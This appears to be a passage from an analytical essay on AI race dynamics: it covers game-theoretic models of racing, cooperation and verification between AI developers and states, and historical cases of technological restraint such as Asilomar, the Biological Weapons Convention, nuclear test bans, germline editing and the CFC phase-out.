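Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational enough to know it. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous.

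If a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before it finished, or to steal its results. An advantage that large would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state that built it kept control, whoever ran the system could overpower the country's own institutions, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would build superintelligence only if it expected a rival to do so.

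They also argue that verification could be "far from perfect" and still prevent a race. Their payoffs support this. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, so a government that was only 12% confident that its rival would hold back would still do so itself.

But an example in the same paper points the other way. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident in China's restraint, which is a very demanding standard for inspectors. If the risks of war and domestic upheaval raised the total risk of building to 40%, then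 60% confidence would be enough. How good verification must be depends heavily on these guesses.

The argument also covers less than a general slowdown. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart, so they propose controlling only superintelligence projects. Today's frontier models are also commercial products, so restraining them has a commercial cost that their argument largely avoids.

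*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which is ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model varies the harm from losing control, the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If both states think a catastrophe would be harmful enough, both pause, and if both think the harm would be small enough, both race. Between these extremes, some conditions produce an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does. In others, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The incentive to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level.

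Roussel and colleagues say there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium, but they expect more room as people come to see AI as more dangerous. They rely partly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how a government would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing the race. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

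### Cutting corners by degrees

Developers can also keep racing while taking more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

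A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

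$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{\mu}{en},\qquad \text{risk of disaster}=1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If *µ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
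|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them and, less obviously, more information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams or merging them.

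Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a risk of about 3% with two teams and just over 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model's main weakness is that each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. The model also doesn't let teams agree to build nothing. These assumptions matter most for the result about information, because a team that discovers a rival cutting corners on safety can't later retaliate or reward better behaviour.

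### What makes cooperation between companies more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when competing companies would all invest properly in safety. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, used a general payoff table. A company gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect. If *p* is the probability it gives to the other company cooperating, it should cooperate when

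$$pa+(1-p)b>pc+(1-p)d$$

In their model, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (a high *p*), gain a lot when everyone cooperates (*a*), lose little if they cooperate and others defect (*b*), gain little by defecting while others cooperate (*c*) and lose a lot when everyone defects (*d*).

Some of these conditions are more useful than others. In a prisoner's dilemma, *c* is larger than *a* and *d* is larger than *b*, so no value of *p* satisfies the inequality. Meetings and public promises can raise trust between companies, but trust will not make them cooperate unless something else, such as regulation or liability, changes the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think regulation and liability are the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

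Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean keeping up an acceptable standard of safety while still competing on research. A slowdown would require companies to give up some of that research, so an honest company would lose more if its rivals cheated. Askell and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because companies deal with each other many times and can reward or punish past behaviour. They concede in a footnote that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a game played once.

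### When rivals meet again and again

Repetition can make cooperation rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that both developers hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, and that both then race forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer gives to the next round compared with the present one. If cheating comes to light after *k* rounds, a cheat gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* in every round after that, while an honest developer gets *R* forever. Honesty pays if

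$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;T\,\frac{1-\delta^{k}}{1-\delta}+\delta^{k}\,\frac{P}{1-\delta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta^{k}\ge\frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The minimum *δ* is therefore 0.5 if cheating is detected after one round, about 0.79 if detection takes three rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. An agreement between quite impatient rivals can last if verification is fast, but the slower it is, the more they must care about the future.

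Ordinary impatience probably wouldn't lead to cheating. With these payoffs, an investor who discounts the future at 10% a year would not cheat even if cheating took seven years to discover. But *δ* also includes the chance that there will be another round. If the contest has a 10% chance of ending each month, *δ* is at most 0.9, and inspectors must find cheating within about six months to deter it. If the chance is 20%, they have about three months.

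Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put the danger of AI into a game of this kind. Two firms choose how fast to improve their models while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the better model is ahead of safety, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest case, where the disaster rate *λ* is constant whenever a model is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

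- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and lasting joint restraint is not an equilibrium.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Greater danger makes restraint easier, because a disaster would also destroy the profits of a firm that cheats. Faster safety research also helps, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. The problem arises when a risk is unacceptable to society but too small to change the behaviour of a firm that cares only about profit.

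Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their newest models for a time *L* before releasing them. A firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms keep pacing only if *L* is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh recommend letting outside evaluators see unreleased models. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that fast detection also helps firms stop. If a firm quickly learns that its rival has stopped, it has little time to pull ahead before it stops too, so it has little reason to wait for the rival to stop first.

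In these repeated-game models, information makes the race safer because firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous, but in their model the teams learn how close the race is and have only one move.

A pause can also become harder to keep as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop improving frontier AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. In its example, the country behind could at first cheat and catch a leader that had stopped in 12 months. After two years of pausing, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have more chips. The leader would then have less time to respond, so deterring a secret advance would take more monitoring. The example assumes that if the leader cheats instead, the other country always has 12 months to respond.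 About 19 months into the pause, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes cooperation impossible from the start. Gan's figures are illustrative, not estimates, but any pause that lets the supply of chips grow would face this problem.

### When the first winner ends the race

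Repetition sustains cooperation only if honest players will still be able to punish cheating when they discover it. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can be punished for cheating in it. Everyone then expects cheating in the last round whatever happens earlier, so they have no reason to be honest in the round before it either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so nobody cooperates even in the first.

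The prospect of a decisive victory causes the same trouble, even when its date is unknown. With the payoffs above, *δ* = 0.9 and discovery after three rounds, honesty is worth 30 in total and cheating about 21, so the agreement holds. But a three-round head start might also give the cheater a chance of winning for good and collecting 5 in every later round, which is worth 50 at the moment of victory. Cheating becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 31%. The threat of punishment would not deter a cheater that was certain it would win.

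The danger of a reckless win also discourages cheating. If the winner had an even chance of destroying itself and getting nothing more, victory would be worth 25, and a cheat would need about an 84% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. Fast verification helps too, because it shortens the cheat's head start and makes a decisive lead less likely.

Nobody knows whether AI has a finishing line of this kind. In 2019, Askell and colleagues considered the case for one speculative and thought companies might instead compete forever to stay slightly ahead. The main reason to expect a finishing line is recursive self-improvement, since a developer whose AI is better at AI research could use it to widen its lead. If its rivals could still catch up, the developer would have to consider how they would respond. Agreements to slow down are therefore easiest to sustain before anyone believes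 the finish is near.

### Where the numbers come from and who the players are

No one has measured the payoffs in a real AI race. The revenue a company would lose by delaying alone gives a rough idea of part of the temptation to cheat, but the payoffs depend more on how much a few executives and officials think superhuman AI would be worth and how likely they think it is to kill them. Their public statements are a poor guide to these beliefs because they may be self-serving. Small changes in the payoffs can turn one game into another, so a modeller can usually find plausible numbers to conclude either that the players will race or that they will hold back.

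Treating a company as a single rational player hides disagreements inside it. Investors, founders and safety researchers at the same developer may rank the outcomes differently, so its behaviour depends on who decides. Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders on ordinary matters, while OpenAI needs new money from investors who may not share its leaders' worries. Government decisions also depend on who makes them, and a president with two years left in office may give much less weight to the distant future than the country would. Askell and colleagues add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

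Real players also make mistakes. A company might underinvest in safety without meaning to break a promise, or its rival might misread a harmless training run as cheating. Under a grim trigger, one such error would end the agreement for good. A workable agreement would need some forgiveness, but more forgiveness would let a deliberate cheat gain more before anyone responds.

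## Past restraint in weapons and laboratory science

In the second half of the twentieth century, governments and scientists agreed to give up biological weapons, above-ground nuclear tests and, for a few months, some promising experiments in biology, even though rivals might have gone ahead with them. These cases are relevant to AI only if the people involved wanted the technology, could have had it and actually went without it.

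### How researchers gathered the cases

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. In online comments, he described a working list of about 160 candidate cases, including unilateral decisions, joint decisions and decisions imposed by outsiders. He rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, but acknowledged that the ratings were subjective and that many cases needed much more analysis.

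Some of the essay's examples fall outside his definition because nobody chose the delay. The flying shuttle, for instance, is a simple weaving device, but it appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. The essay also says that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine, though the weak batteries of the time surely mattered too. Other examples fit better, such as a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but nobody built, with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

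AI Impacts, where Grace works, uses a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm that would fall mainly on others. A general who cancels a weapon because it might kill his own troops doesn't count. An AI company that stopped because its leaders feared dying in an AI disaster wouldn't count either, although that fear makes restraint rational in Grace's own games.

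AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists weapons and the genetic engineering of humans as plausible cases that the project's researchers had not investigated. By October 2023 they had investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one and answer a standard set of questions about it.

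Both collections were compiled by looking for restraint, so we can't use them to estimate how often it happens. An estimate would require a list of every dangerous technology that people were tempted to build, including those they built. The closest we have is for nuclear weapons, where Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten countries built a bomb: the nine that Robichaud (2023), in *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, counts as armed today, and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. So about 70% of the programmes ended without a bomb. This figure probably overstates restraint, because a government that only considered a programme may never have been strongly tempted.

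Maas thinks there is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the failures of arms control and tend to overlook weapons that nobody built. He is probably right that many cases of restraint are missing from the lists, but we would also need to know how many failures are missing.

Some technologies on the lists may have been unpromising. Grace, whose own examples include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, adds that "maybe these just aren't useful". Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that states abandoned a weapon because it could never have worked, and that they would have raced to build it if they had seen a chance of success. The best evidence is what the decision-makers believed at the time and whether anyone else went ahead.

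Secret programmes are another difficulty, because a country that has hidden its work can look like one that has stopped. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives Soviet biological weapons research as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

Even the genuine cases of restraint may not apply to AI. According to Maas, unilateral restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses in the meantime, belonged to a single institution, or repelled the public. He finds these features weak or absent in AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We can prevent progress* objects that none of its examples combined large economic costs, little political attention and a need for fast global coordination. The point about political attention is weaker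 now, since AI executives discussed a slowdown with the White House in 2026, but the other two still apply.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium and Asilomar

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, said in a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that the instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer-causing gene could spread among people, and he urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

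Two years later John Morrow, another student in Berg's laboratory, joined Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it. Morrow had seen what happened to Mertz and chose a frog gene partly because it was much less likely to alarm anyone. Berg, who hadn't known about the experiment, was upset to lose the credit for cloning the first animal gene. Mertz's restraint had steered the field towards a safer experiment without stopping it, but had put her own laboratory at a disadvantage.

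Morrow's result also meant that scientists could put almost any gene into bacteria, including dangerous ones. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the first kind as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second as those that would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA able to infect bacteria. They asked researchers only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and they called for official guidelines and an international meeting. The pause was narrow enough that much of the field could carry on.

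Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, yet The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* calls it widely accepted. The small size of the field must have helped. Only a handful of laboratories in the world could do this kind of work, according to Cernea Clark (2025) in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, and a scientist who violated the moratorium would have had trouble keeping the work secret or publishing the results.

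The pause lasted about seven months, until the international meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, a principle that *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out. They also ruled out a few experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into formal guidelines. The guidelines applied to institutions that took federal money for recombinant DNA work, as *Pathogen Security* explains. They did not cover private companies, but the companies complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

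The guidelines still exist, but regulators soon relaxed them. European governments built a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg for the riskiest experiments, but looser international rules quickly made it obsolete. Imperiale and Casadevall consider the original fears greatly overstated. Scientists could test those fears by experimenting in stages under containment. This would be harder with AI if the worst dangers appeared only in the most capable systems.

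Cernea Clark reports that Luis Campos, a historian who has studied the Asilomar conference closely, distinguishes three ways of remembering it: as a model of responsible self-government by scientists, as a needless disruption of good research, or as an elitist attempt to escape outside regulation.

There is good evidence for the third reading. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later statement that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". *Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. At the opening session, the biologist David Baltimore excluded human genetic engineering and military uses from discussion. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control genetic research, but left him out. Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan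 Public (2025) that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

The choice of participants may have affected the rules too. Stanley Falkow, who worked on bacteria, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who studied microorganisms. He recalled that virologists had dominated the discussions.

Some Europeans were suspicious of the moratorium from the start. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, reported a colleague's theory that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would collect the first interesting results and then ask everyone else to stop. Critics of Amodei's call for pacing make much the same accusation against him. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that self-regulation of this kind protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but makes the public distrust them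 later.

Both readings can be true. The scientists put off experiments they wanted to do, partly to keep politicians from stepping in. Fear of a stricter law can be a good reason to accept a milder rule. AI companies had less reason to fear such a law in 2026, when the president opposed a slowdown.

Very little commercial money was at stake when the scientists agreed to pause. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and both named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. Some of Stanford's own biochemists worried about how it would look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, and its first venture capital investment was $100,000. Anthropic's share sale raised more than 100,000 times as much, even after adjusting for inflation.

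Compliance seems to have weakened once laboratories were competing to develop a product. Researchers at UCSF broke the NIH rules while trying to clone the gene for insulin, by using carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. Their rival, Genentech, built its insulin gene chemically, which put the work under looser rules. Yi concludes that the commercial races after Asilomar provide little evidence of effective regulation. That may be too harsh, since there was only one known breach among many laboratories. But it came from a team under commercial pressure, and AI developers already have the customers, debts and shareholders that gene cloning lacked in 1974. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* similarly argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may.

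### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that were slow to act and hard to aim, especially when the country already had nuclear ones. They also worried that American research would help poorer states make cheap weapons of mass destruction.

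The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but lets them work with dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states and only five that have neither signed nor ratified. The treaty has no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are difficult to identify. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

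The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, which worked with military laboratories on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that it existed in 1992.

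The Soviet leadership cheated for about fourteen years before its rivals had firm evidence. In a fast AI race, inspectors might have only a few months to find cheating. Frontier AI needs large data centres, which are easier to see than a flask of anthrax, but the Soviet programme was also large, and it stayed hidden because its buildings looked like those of an ordinary industry. Korzekwa sees a similar difficulty with AI, because a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine.

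The Soviet programme partly answers Grace's doubt about whether biological weapons were useful, since at least one government wanted them enough to spend heavily and risk a scandal. The United States had less reason to want them, and less to lose if another country cheated, because its nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. A country that held back on AI while its rival secretly built a decisive system might have nothing to fall back on.

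Imperiale and Casadevall say the treaty has kept people safe from biological warfare, and point out that in 50 years nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another. That is encouraging, but it is hard to give the treaty much of the credit. The Soviet Union had biological weapons for much of that time and didn't use them, probably for the same reasons Nixon's advisers thought them useless.

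No company sold biological weapons, so banning them cost industry almost nothing. Inspections would have cost more. The treaty's member states spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a system of visits and declarations, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies. AI developers also have valuable secrets, and under an agreement to slow down they would have to both admit inspectors and give up revenue.

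### Nuclear test bans and non-proliferation

Nuclear explosions are hard to hide. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. No treaty required them to stop, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. It had begun preparing before it announced the end of its pause, and within two months it set off the largest bomb in history. An AI developer could also use a pause to prepare for resuming work.

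In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could check on the others by collecting radioactive dust from the air and, later, by using satellites. The treaty left out underground tests because seismometers could not reliably distinguish a small one from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

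Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing the treaty. France and China did not join, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public, but it hardly slowed the development of weapons.

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, is sceptical of the experts who promoted arms control in those years. In his account, experts at universities and think tanks gained power and money by advising the government. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses Wilson's book of the same name, which describes a "doctrine of development without deployment" that kept Cold War science funded. Delaying an AI release has some of the same appeal, because the developer can present the delay as restraint without slowing its own work.

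The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories supports it. It has never come into force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Still, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 2001 and 2025. The older nuclear powers had data from hundreds of past tests and could use computer simulations for much of the rest, so they gave up fairly little by stopping. Frontier AI developers have no comparable substitute for training new models.

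The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts who may have nuclear weapons. It recognised five nuclear powers, which kept their weapons and promised to negotiate on disarmament. Every other member promised not to acquire any, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track members' uranium and plutonium, which a country can't easily make without large and unusual plants.

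President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Robichaud counts only nine, and stresses that this outcome was hardly inevitable. *Is Nuclear Non-proliferation Utopian?* (Goldschmidt, 2010) defends non-proliferation against the charge of utopianism. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then obtained broader powers to look for undeclared sites.

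The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably explains only part of why so few states have nuclear weapons. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa dismantled six finished weapons as apartheid was ending. Maas also finds that states gave up technologies for many reasons besides concern about risk, including cost, infighting and political instability.

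The nuclear precedent is limited for AI mainly because the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons while they and their allies persuaded most other countries not to develop their own. The United States and China already lead AI development, so a slowdown would require them to restrain themselves. The nuclear powers did this mainly by limiting testing.

Governments were the only customers for nuclear weapons, so no company lost a market when a country decided against them. In the 1960s American engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals commercially with nuclear explosions. The test bans helped end those hopes, which AI Impacts lists as a plausible case of restraint, but nobody was earning money from the idea yet. The reactor industry gained from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because members could buy its products under inspection. Negotiators on AI would find it harder to offer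 companies a similar bargain, because the frontier model that may be dangerous is also the one customers most want.

### Human germline editing and He Jiankui

Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting person's descendants can inherit the change. According to *Governing with public engagement*, an American presidential commission drew a line in 1982 between this and treating a patient's other cells. For thirty years hardly anyone could cross that line. Then, in 2012, scientists showed how to use CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA.

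In 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to use the new gene-editing tool CRISPR to make genetically altered babies while its safety and ethics remained unsettled. *Trust in Science* notes that they presented Asilomar as the beginning of the same discussion. No global treaty followed, but many countries had their own laws or funding rules against germline editing. Elsewhere, preventing it depended on hospitals, ethics committees and scientists' reputations. Grace considers this a notable success because countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to refrain.

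In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the trial was born the next year. He had used forged ethics documents, and a few American scientists had known something of his plans but had not raised a public alarm. The public learned of the trial after the twins were born, when a journalist found records of it and He published videos about it.

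Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. In 2019 a group of scientists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, called for every country to adopt a formal moratorium of several years on such implantation, but governments never did. No further births from edited embryos came to light in the years that followed.

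The norm failed to prevent the first breach but may well have prevented others, because He Jiankui expected fame and instead was disgraced and sent to prison. Whether that counts as a success depends on how much harm one breach can do. Korzekwa argues that the danger from most past technologies grew with the number of times people used them, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. If he is right, a norm that deters people only after the first breach would come too late for AI.

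He Jiankui also had less commercial temptation to break the rules than an AI executive would. In 2018 no company could legally sell edited babies in any large market, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could avoid it by screening their embryos. A country hoping to gain an advantage from edited citizens would have to wait a generation for them to grow up, while an AI developer can earn money from a new model within weeks. Investors have since taken more interest in germline editing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study how to do it safely.

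## Past restraint against commercial interests

Companies stood to lose money when governments tried to limit ozone-depleting refrigerants, nuclear reactors, genetically modified seeds, supersonic airliners, encryption software and fossil fuels, all of which already had customers or orders. The refrigerants almost disappeared, and American nuclear power, modified crops in Europe and supersonic airliners ended up far smaller than their makers had planned. Limits on exporting encryption collapsed, and fossil fuel use kept growing. Grace guesses that the economic forces behind new technologies are "feebler than commonly thought", citing nuclear energy and modified food among her examples. These cases partly support her, but refrigerants, reactors and supersonic airliners were all disappointing businesses by the time their makers gave them up.

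### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, non-toxic chemicals, to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and make foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

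DuPont took fourteen years to go from defending CFCs to calling for their abolition. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the industry at first asked politicians to wait two or three years for more research. It warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. In a later position statement, DuPont said it had thought any damage would be gradual and that there was therefore time to settle the science before regulating further.

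Consumers acted faster than the scientists. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large household products company, announced that it would remove CFCs from its sprays. Other companies followed, and the American government then banned most aerosol uses. European governments refused to do the same. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed, so CFC prices didn't rise in real terms for more than a decade. Most of this loss was probably a fall in demand at home, rather than the loss of customers to foreign competitors that opponents of an American AI slowdown predict. CFCs were expensive to transport, so few customers can have switched to European suppliers. AI customers can switch to a foreign model much more easily.

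DuPont knew of possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts the company's spending on them in those years at about $70 million. The candidates were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In the early 1980s, new reports lowered the estimate of expected ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulation, so DuPont stopped funding the research.

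British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. In 1986, DuPont's own scientists concluded that rising CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and that September the company publicly supported international limits. It expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and it preferred a treaty that also bound its competitors.

DuPont could also expect to profit from a treaty. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, and only a few large companies could make them. If a producer sold 40% of its old volume at five times the old price, for example, its revenue would double. Customers could afford the increase because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they wouldn't pay it voluntarily while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes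 by restricting CFCs.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection*. The treaty required a 50% cut in CFC production and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a holdout couldn't easily become the world's supplier. Six months later, a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. DuPont responded within a week by calling the treaty too weak and urging a total phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas set the end of the century as the company's deadline.

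DuPont had no finished replacement for CFCs when it promised to stop making them. Its best candidate for refrigerators still faced at least five years of safety tests, and a promising solvent for electronics had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries comply.

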